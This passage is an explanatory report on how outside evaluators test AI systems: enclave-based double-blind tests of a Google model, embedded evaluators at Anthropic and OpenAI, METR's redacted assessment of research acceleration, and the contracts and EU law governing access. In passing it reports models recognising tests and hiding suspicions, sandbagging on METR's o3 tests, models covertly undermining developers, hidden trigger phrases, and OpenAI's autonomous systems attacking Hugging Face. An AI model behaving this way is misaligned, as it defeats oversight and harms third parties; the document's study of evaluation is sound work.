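The second was Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which wrote its own prompts to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. A government may know about local tensions and slurs that an international benchmark would not cover. It is unclear who scored the responses.

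The enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor, whose TDX feature encrypts its memory, and one Nvidia H100 graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google streamed the model's weights into the enclave. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or responses.

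The technical report and the announcements from Google and OpenMined do not give scores for either test or the number of prompts the evaluators used. They show that two organisations managed to run a test in this way, but not how safe the model was. The participants also wrote the technical report themselves. Half of its 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and the others come from the four partner organisations.

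The choice of model made the pilot easier. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates a preview of the model to June 2025, so it was more than a year old by the announcement. Google probably risked less than it would have with its newest model. The model also ran on one graphics chip. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone, or at least 13 such chips. Trask and colleagues say that testing the largest models will take clusters of enclaves with encrypted connections between them, which they have not built yet.

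### What Google might still have been able to see

The pilot did not fully follow the design. Google's model used some proprietary components, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all of the code or confirm that the hidden parts kept to an allow-list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. The allow-list was supposed to make hidden code safe, so for those components AVERI had to trust Google.

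Outsiders could not fully check the enclave's operating system either. Google publishes its source code and the expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the build process. But nobody else can build an identical copy, because the process uses private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI had to rely partly on Google to confirm that Google's machine was running the right software.

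Running the test on Google Cloud made these gaps more serious because the cloud provider was also the vendor that was not supposed to see the prompts. Enclaves are usually meant to stop the cloud provider from reading data without the chip manufacturer's help. Google would have needed help from a chip manufacturer or a hardware flaw to read the encrypted memory from outside, but some of its own uninspected code was already inside the enclave. Using another company's cloud would have separated the two roles, though Google would then have had to trust a competitor's data centre with its model's weights.

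Enclaves have weaknesses too. Researchers have extracted secrets from several designs by measuring how long operations take, how much power a chip uses or which parts of memory it reads. Others have attacked enclaves by attaching equipment to a machine's memory. Manufacturers fix many such flaws but often do not promise protection against someone with physical access, which a cloud provider always has. An attacker who obtained a chip's signing key could forge an attestation for a machine with no protection.

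Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", a stronger claim than the technical report supports. The pilot probably made an accidental leak much less likely, because the prompts did not pass through Google's ordinary interface as readable text. But AVERI still had to trust Google not to look at the prompts on purpose.

### Earlier attempts

OpenMined had tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how Anthropic supplied the model and the institute supplied biology questions and the code to run them. The enclave hid the questions from Anthropic and the model's weights from the institute, and it ran only code that both had approved. Once they had loaded everything, the test took less than two hours.

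Neither side risked exposing secrets, because the model and the questions were both public. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the questions were five rows from a dataset called CAMEL Biology. Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code, and the institute could see the model's architecture, so the method did not yet hide everything a real test might need to hide. The 2026 pilot was the first to use a vendor's real weights and an evaluator's real secret prompts.

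An earlier OpenMined project, with the French video site Dailymotion, gave outsiders even less freedom. Researchers wrote code using mock data, and Dailymotion reviewed the code before running it on its real records. The researchers found that the site's recommendations did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. But they could analyse only data that Dailymotion already had, whereas evaluators using an enclave can bring their own questions.

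TRUCE, which Rajore and colleagues built at Microsoft Research India, lets evaluators and vendors choose whether to trust the vendor with the questions, the evaluator with the model, or a third party with both, a role NIST plays for face recognition. If they trust nobody, they can use an enclave or a cryptographic method called *secure multi-party computation*, in which two computers exchange scrambled numbers and neither sees the other's data.

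Rajore and colleagues timed these options with Llama 2, an open model with seven billion parameters, on a test of 5,153 items. The total times below are calculated from their average time per item:

| Method | Time per item | Whole test | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | 0.053 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 26 GB |
| Enclave | 0.054 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 26 GB |
| Cryptography | 12.3 seconds | 17.6 hours | 199,000 GB |

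The enclave was about 1% slower than an ordinary machine, though it was 18% slower with a much smaller language model. The cryptographic method does not rely on secret keys inside a chip, but it took about 230 times as long and requires both sides to know the model's architecture. Enclaves are far more practical for large models. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle now is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

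MedPerf, a platform from MLCommons, sends medical AI models to hospitals so that patients' data never leave. The London eye-screening test similarly ran vendors' software inside a trusted research environment. But a vendor that sends out its model has to trust whoever receives it. MedPerf has since tested encrypted medical imaging models inside a Google Cloud enclave.

### Problems that secrecy does not solve

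A secret test can still measure the wrong thing. A benchmark presented as a test of general intelligence might consist mostly of programming questions, and outsiders who cannot see the questions would not find out. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a benchmark's content (its questions, answers and scoring rules) secret but publishing its design, which covers what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The College Board does roughly this with the SAT, keeping the current questions secret but publishing detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades.

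Outsiders know from the published design which kinds of harm the AVERI test's prompts covered, but they cannot read the responses and judge for themselves which were harmful. Two careful people might disagree about whether a vague answer about explosives counts as help. If AVERI had published a score, nobody else could have checked how much it depended on such judgments.

Rajore and colleagues suggest that an auditor check a secret test by judging 100 of its questions, chosen at random. If fewer than 95% of all the questions are good, the chance that all 100 will pass is less than 0.6% (0.95^100 ≈ 0.006). Before the auditor chooses, the test's owner makes a *cryptographic commitment* to every question, which works like sealing each one in an envelope and stops the owner from swapping in better ones later. The enclave can check the same commitments to prove that it ran the audited test. But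 the auditor sees 100 secret questions, and a test in which every question is good can still leave out an important topic.

The owners of secret tests may also have conflicts of interest. Truong and colleagues cite Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and also ranks models on its own private tests. Its training data could resemble its test questions, which would give its customers an advantage that outsiders could not easily detect.

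An enclave also does not prove that the model inside it is the one the public uses. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a vendor could submit one version for testing and release another. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. An AI vendor would not need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place. An evaluator could send harmless prompts to both the enclave and the public service and compare the answers. This would catch a crude swap but might miss a small change in how the model handles dangerous requests.

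After one outside audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more problems if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that vendors could instead give evaluators more information about the model, which would keep the evaluators more independent. This information would help evaluators find failures, but vendors would still have difficulty fixing them without seeing the prompts that caused them. An evaluator that finds a serious failure may therefore have to reveal some of its prompts and write new ones for the next test.

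Finally, the pilot's evaluators saw only the model's responses. Evaluators may need to examine a model's internal calculations to answer some questions, such as whether it is hiding an ability or still holds dangerous knowledge that its developers tried to remove. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave that would let evaluators measure those calculations without copying the weights. Someone still has to build and test the measuring tools, and a vendor would have to agree to their use.

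## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Testing a finished model's answers, as in Google's pilot, cannot show how a company trained the model or what newer models are doing inside the company before release. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, promised outside evaluators much deeper access to unreleased models, internal records and staff. People in the field call evaluators who work inside a company this way *embedded evaluators*. They see far more than a customer does, but the company controls much of what they see and some of what they publish.

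### Tests shortly before release

Until 2026, outside tests of the most capable models usually took place shortly before release. The developer let an outside organisation query a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model saved during training. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, and in November 2025 it described them as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. The GPT-5 tests included deception, cyberattacks and long periods of unsupervised work. Evaluators could therefore often bring their own tasks, but developers gave access voluntarily, as Apollo Research (2026) points out, and decided who got it and for how long.

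Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, received an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, according to a passage from the model's documentation that Ivanov quoted in an online forum. Apollo said it could not properly assess the model's *alignment*, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intend, partly because the model recognised tests so readily.

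Developers also reviewed what evaluators published. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested GPT-5 in 2025. Sato, a METR employee, later listed what METR had cut from the public version: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under stricter terms. They had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

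A reviewer with little access can still find mistakes. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and in summarizing the results it counted a missing answer as negative. METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

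Access had already begun to widen by then. For a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### The case for earlier access

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint comes too late. Companies may use a model internally long before release, and a misaligned one could do damage then, for example by tampering with its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and outsiders cannot test these procedures by querying a checkpoint. Apollo adds that models recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use.

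Apollo wanted to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to benefit from this argument, but it could cite a real case. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo says the problem arose in development long before the final checkpoint, so a test just before release could not have caught it.

Deeper access only partly solves the problem of models recognising tests. Evaluators who can read a model's reasoning may notice when it suspects a test, and those with internal records can see how it behaved in ordinary work. But Apollo expects more capable models to be better at hiding their suspicions. Early tests also can't replace late ones, because further training may change how a model behaves.

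### The promises and the dispute over publication

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies called for slower development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the evaluators "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitments but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators got too little access or too few resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

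The companies also promised evaluators freedom to publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But two unnamed people familiar with the private negotiations said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

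The companies feared that published findings would reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators would take what they had learned to a rival. One of Reuters' sources said the negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

Both precautions could make the evaluation worse. Watching the evaluators would reveal their tests, which Google's pilot tried to keep secret. A ban on working at two companies at once could keep out experienced evaluators if it applied to whole organisations. METR, for example, has since agreed to work with OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

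The harder problem is that the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk, as another person told Reuters. For example, a measure of how efficiently a company trains its models would help a rival, but an evaluator needs it to estimate how soon those models could become dangerous.

OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessors in September. The principles give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible if publication would show attackers an open weakness, but it is harder to justify for a finding about how the company makes decisions.

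### What the agreements allow

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It said evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators.

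The table compares METR's completed assessment at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI pilots. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are the main sources for the pilots' terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
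| Time | 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Who chooses the tests | METR, but Anthropic could refuse requests | Apollo, within four agreed questions | Transluce, using models and records that OpenAI selects |
| Evaluator's own tests | None on unreleased models | Yes, on selected models | Some, on the models provided |
| Company's say over publication | Could redact any non-public information | Can request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

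METR's work at OpenAI will focus on the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, which let METR set its own priorities within that run and repeat its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI chose the run, so METR needs permission to follow a problem into another run.

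Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal calculations, will analyse OpenAI's models with its own software. It plans to publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but outsiders should give it less weight than a test whose main purpose is to inform the public.

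Evaluators may need to repeat a test whenever a model changes. Apollo will work in two stages, and Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, though it has not settled the details with OpenAI. Because companies grant access voluntarily, they must agree to any later round.

Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Apollo's main argument for embedding evaluators was that serious risks may arise from those models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will get Transluce's full report, but the public will not. Transluce can say whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and it will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

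OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee outside the approved group therefore cannot discuss a problem with Apollo in confidence. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

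Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise, and the published terms support that conclusion.

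The terms protect evaluators from some financial pressure. Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs, supplies the devices it works on and must approve its embedded staff. METR took no payment from Anthropic either, and its updates page says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But METR acknowledges on its website that its work depends on access and free model use supplied by AI companies, and even a well-funded evaluator can lose its access if it annoys a company.

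### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic began before the September promises. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If AI helps build new models, they may improve faster than outsiders can assess them.

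Anthropic gave METR measures from different stages of training, figures on computing power, the scores of unreleased models, estimates of how much AI was helping and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). It also held about 15 interviews with staff. But METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). So METR mostly re-analysed Anthropic's own records, as researchers do with self-driving companies' reports, although it could also ask the people who made the records what they meant.

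Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

One part of the evidence was an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied other choices in the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the index alone is weak evidence for a doubling.

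Including other developers' models gave an estimate of 1.4. METR said this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

According to Mowshowitz, an earlier estimate had put the acceleration at about 1.7, and newer, unreleased internal models raised it to about 1.9. These models also made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump. An outsider with access only to released models could not have seen either effect.

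The answer also depended on what "faster" means. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An employee may write code 12 times faster but wait as long as before for a training run to finish, so the company's models may not improve anywhere near 12 times faster. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

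METR could also compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public statement was accurate as a central estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close to 2 the estimate was. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

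### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. That evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but cannot check whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions.

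Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same grounds and said the details were commercially sensitive. The concern about helping other developers go faster is a better argument than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets, because publishing ways to accelerate AI research could worsen the risk that METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and a reader cannot tell which purpose a particular redaction served.

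Anthropic also controlled part of the scope. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this, and also that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

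Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make outside evaluations useful now that companies have promised access. The point in its title applies to METR's assessment. Readers did not get most of the evidence, and METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together. Two careful teams might therefore reach different conclusions from the same records.

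Auditors normally check a claim against a settled standard. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that nobody yet has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and argues that researchers can't develop such standards if they have to rely on evaluators' private judgement. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

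Full publication would answer Cotra's objection but not Anthropic's. Letting a second team examine the same confidential evidence and publish its own conclusion would be a partial solution. If the teams agreed, readers would have some reason to trust a result they cannot check, and if they disagreed, readers would see how much depends on judgement. The OpenAI pilots come closest to this on alignment, which Apollo, METR and Transluce will all study, but with different questions and different access.

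## Access terms, laws and the objections of vendors

Evaluators' access varies much more between kinds of test than it did among the evaluators at OpenAI. The table compares the arrangements in the cases above with two others: a public interface, which anyone with an account can use to send questions to a system, and published model weights, which anyone can download.

| Way in | Who supplies the data | Who runs the system | Who can refuse | Who can publish | What stays hidden |
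|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer use (sepsis alarm) | Customer | Customer | Vendor, by not selling or by limiting the licence | Customer, unless the licence forbids it | Training data, sometimes the formula |
| Submission to a neutral host (eye screening, NIST's face tests) | Host | Host | Any vendor | Host | Code from the host, test data from the vendor |
| Government laboratory (police face search) | Laboratory and police | Laboratory | Ministry that commissions the test | Ministry | Code, and the threshold police used |
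| Court order (DNA software) | Vendor gives code and records, defence can add samples | Defence expert, if the order allows it | Judge | Defence, within the protective order | Code from the public |
| Enclave (Google's model) | Evaluator | Enclave, with code both sides approve | Either side | Whoever the agreement names | Prompts from the vendor, weights from the evaluator |
| Embedded staff (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Company, sometimes also the evaluator | Company or evaluator, on terms the company sets | Company | Evaluator, after the company's redactions | Redacted evidence |
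| Public interface | Evaluator | Vendor | Vendor, by closing the account | Evaluator, unless the terms forbid it | Internals, unannounced changes |
| Downloadable weights | Evaluator | Evaluator | Nobody, after the download | Evaluator, within the licence | Usually the training data |

Vendors can block most of these tests before they begin. The London eye-screening team, for example, could not test systems from the 17 vendors that did not take part. Vendors find it harder to refuse a customer, because they would lose the sale. Published weights give evaluators the most freedom, since the developer cannot take back a copy, change it during the test or watch the test. But the paid product may add filters, hidden instructions and a search tool to the same weights, so results from the downloaded model may not apply to what customers use.

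### What black-box access cannot show

Many outside evaluators see only a system's inputs and outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a thorough audit needs more. Outputs show how a system behaves only on the inputs someone tried, and a chatbot accepts far more inputs than anyone can try. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers only when a prompt contains one particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion such sequences, and trying them all at 1,000 prompts a second would take almost 4,000 years.

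An evaluator who has the weights can calculate how changing each word of a prompt would affect the chance of a dangerous answer, keep the changes that raise it, and repeat. This search may still miss a phrase that produces such an answer, but it is much faster than guessing. The evaluator can also train the model a little more, which may bring out an ability that its safety training had only suppressed. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, training data and the vendor's own test results, which can suggest where to look.

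METR ran into a related limit when it tested OpenAI's o3 model. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) quotes METR's warning that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning the model could have done badly on purpose without METR noticing.

These limits matter less for a sepsis alarm or an eye-screening program. Each answers one question about one kind of input, and a hospital can draw test cases from its own patients. Inputs and outputs are enough to measure the error rate among those patients, but not to rule out a rare or hidden behaviour in a chatbot.

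### Terms that make a test usable

Even when evaluators have the right kind of access, its terms can spoil the test. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It calls for at least open-ended queries, and ideally access to the model's internals, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). Evaluators also need enough computing power and time to explore and refine their tests, and control over the scope, the methods and how they present the results. They must also be open about their methods.

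The evaluator needs a fixed version of the system, with a name or number that others can ask for later. Otherwise the vendor can answer any bad result by saying that the current version is better. That may be true, but nobody can check it without running both versions on the same data.

Query limits can rule out a serious test. By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 queries without a failure, so testing ten conditions takes 30,000. Running them from an account limited to 50 queries an hour would take 25 days.

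Adan and colleagues examined the published terms of the programmes through which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others give researchers free access or computing credits. None of the programmes offered long-term access that renewed automatically. Researchers had to reapply, so someone who published an unwelcome result might have to ask the same company for help with the next test. None of the commercial programmes published rules on what researchers could publish. Researchers therefore cannot know in advance what they may publish, though this doesn't show that companies suppress results.

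Free credits are also funding that the vendor controls. Uhura, a set of test questions in six African languages, used free credits from OpenAI to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and several of its authors worked for OpenAI. Its team designed the test and published independently, but could not have continued if the companies had withdrawn access. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on the company it is testing. The companies' own industry body would start the fund, so the fund's independence would depend on who chose the evaluators.

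An agreement that grants the right to publish also needs a deadline for the company's reply. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving companies a chance to correct factual errors but not to influence the conclusions. Without a deadline, the company can delay a report until nobody uses the tested version any more.

### Who runs the computers

An evaluator can write a test and still depend on someone else to run it. Adan and colleagues therefore distinguish control over a test's design from control over its infrastructure, which includes the computers, data, money and access to models. They looked at three joint tests that an international network of national AI safety institutes ran in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025.

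The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Among the others, Australia ran tests in both 2025 exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office ran tests in the last one. The public records do not show Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the three.

For the July 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote ten tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring instructions. Automatic scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model, and usually most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to spot mistakes in Kiswahili, but they did not control the scorers.

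The study shows how the institutes divided the work but not why they divided it that way. Canada is a rich country, so money alone cannot explain who ran the models. Canada and Kenya may have chosen their roles, and the reports may leave out some of their work.

Adan and colleagues also examined 12 African evaluation projects. Only two reached what they call high independence, and both controlled their design and infrastructure. They acknowledge that this result partly follows from their definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat a test. But the two projects show that independence can be affordable. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used about 20 hours of high-end processor time, which a foundation paid for. A South African team used university computers and some paid cloud services, with no outside funding.

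### Contracts and computer-misuse law

In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published speed tests in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then added a licence term that forbade customers to publish such results without its consent. Other software companies copied the term, which lawyers still call a DeWitt clause. When a vendor enforces one, buyers see only the results that the vendor approves.

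Chatbot terms more often forbid users from bypassing safeguards, which many safety tests try to do. A vendor can enforce this by closing the account, without having to sue.

Some laws limit these clauses. In 2003 a New York court barred the software company Network Associates from telling customers that they could not publish reviews without its permission. The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments. But it protects only people who had no real chance to negotiate, so it probably does not help a hospital that negotiated its contract.

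The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 may protect hospitals better. It bars developers of certified health-records software from restricting what customers say about security, usability and their experience with the product. This plausibly covers a hospital's own count of the sepsis cases the software missed, although the act does not mention accuracy tests.

In the European Union, the Software Directive lets anyone entitled to use a copy of a program observe, study and test how it works, and it voids contract terms that forbid this. It is the closest thing in EU law to a customer's right to test. But it covers only testing done to learn the ideas and principles behind a program, does not mention publishing the results, and applies poorly to a service that runs on the vendor's servers.

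Evaluators also worry about criminal law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to test job sites for discrimination by creating fake profiles, which the sites' terms forbade. A federal court held that breaking those terms would not be a crime under the act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court also read the act narrowly, as covering people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them but not people who misuse access they already have.

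In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and a study of bias or medical accuracy may not count as security research. An evaluator who sends ordinary questions through a paid account faces little risk under the act, but one who gets around a technical block faces more.

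### The safe harbour proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies make two promises to researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow their rules for reporting flaws. The companies would not sue them (a legal safe harbour) or close their accounts for such testing (a technical safe harbour). A company cannot easily tell a researcher from an attacker by their prompts, so the paper suggests that companies either let independent bodies, such as universities, approve researchers in advance or offer a proper appeal to researchers whose accounts they close.

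The widest adoption of such terms so far came through the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused. For their riskiest models, the signatories promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable released version and to one with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to train on the evaluators' inputs without permission, and not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as leaving users' confidential data alone. Companies can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days after they learn of the findings.

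These promises cover much of what Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked for, and evaluators can use the access to ask their own questions. But the companies set the criteria for choosing evaluators and decide how many are enough. The code concerns large-scale dangers from general-purpose models, so it does not help someone who wants to test a hiring tool or an X-ray classifier.

Companies have also opened channels for reporting flaws. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 such channels, run by developers and other organisations, in *FLARE-AI*. Nine allowed public disclosure, but only three let people report anonymously. Anthropic's and Google's main channels, and one of OpenAI's two, accept only reports of security vulnerabilities in the company's own systems. A finding that a model gives worse medical advice in Kiswahili might not qualify. Using a reporting channel also gives no protection from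 a lawsuit unless the company promises it.

Experts have continued to call for legal protection for outside evaluators, including at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for safe harbours limited to auditors who follow established good practice. This condition would make a safe harbour easier for companies to accept, but it could exclude a doctor or journalist who finds a serious failure but doesn't belong to a recognised group.

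### What European law compels

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers. Under *Article 92*, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check that its provider follows the law or to investigate large-scale risks. To check compliance, it must first find that the information the provider supplied is insufficient. The Commission can demand access to the model through its interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

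Detailed rules followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may include the model's weights, the computers that run it, and every level of access the provider's employees have. The Commission can also order the provider to switch off any logging that would record the evaluation. Google's pilot instead used an enclave to keep the evaluators' prompts from the vendor.

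The Commission must consider an expert's contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and experts must declare their interests. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, had criticised the March draft for not requiring such declarations. Uuk also wanted the Commission to publish summaries of its findings and to allow more time for complex models, but the final rules on evaluations include neither change.

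An expert appointed under Article 92 of the EU AI Act could run a model on their own questions. But the Commission chooses the expert and the purpose, and the expert must keep business secrets confidential. Researchers can answer a call for experts but cannot demand a test.

National authorities have different powers over *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, policing and medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check products on sale, full access to a provider's documentation and its training, validation and test data, as far as their tasks require. They can see source code only if they need it to check that the system meets the act's requirements, and only if tests based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

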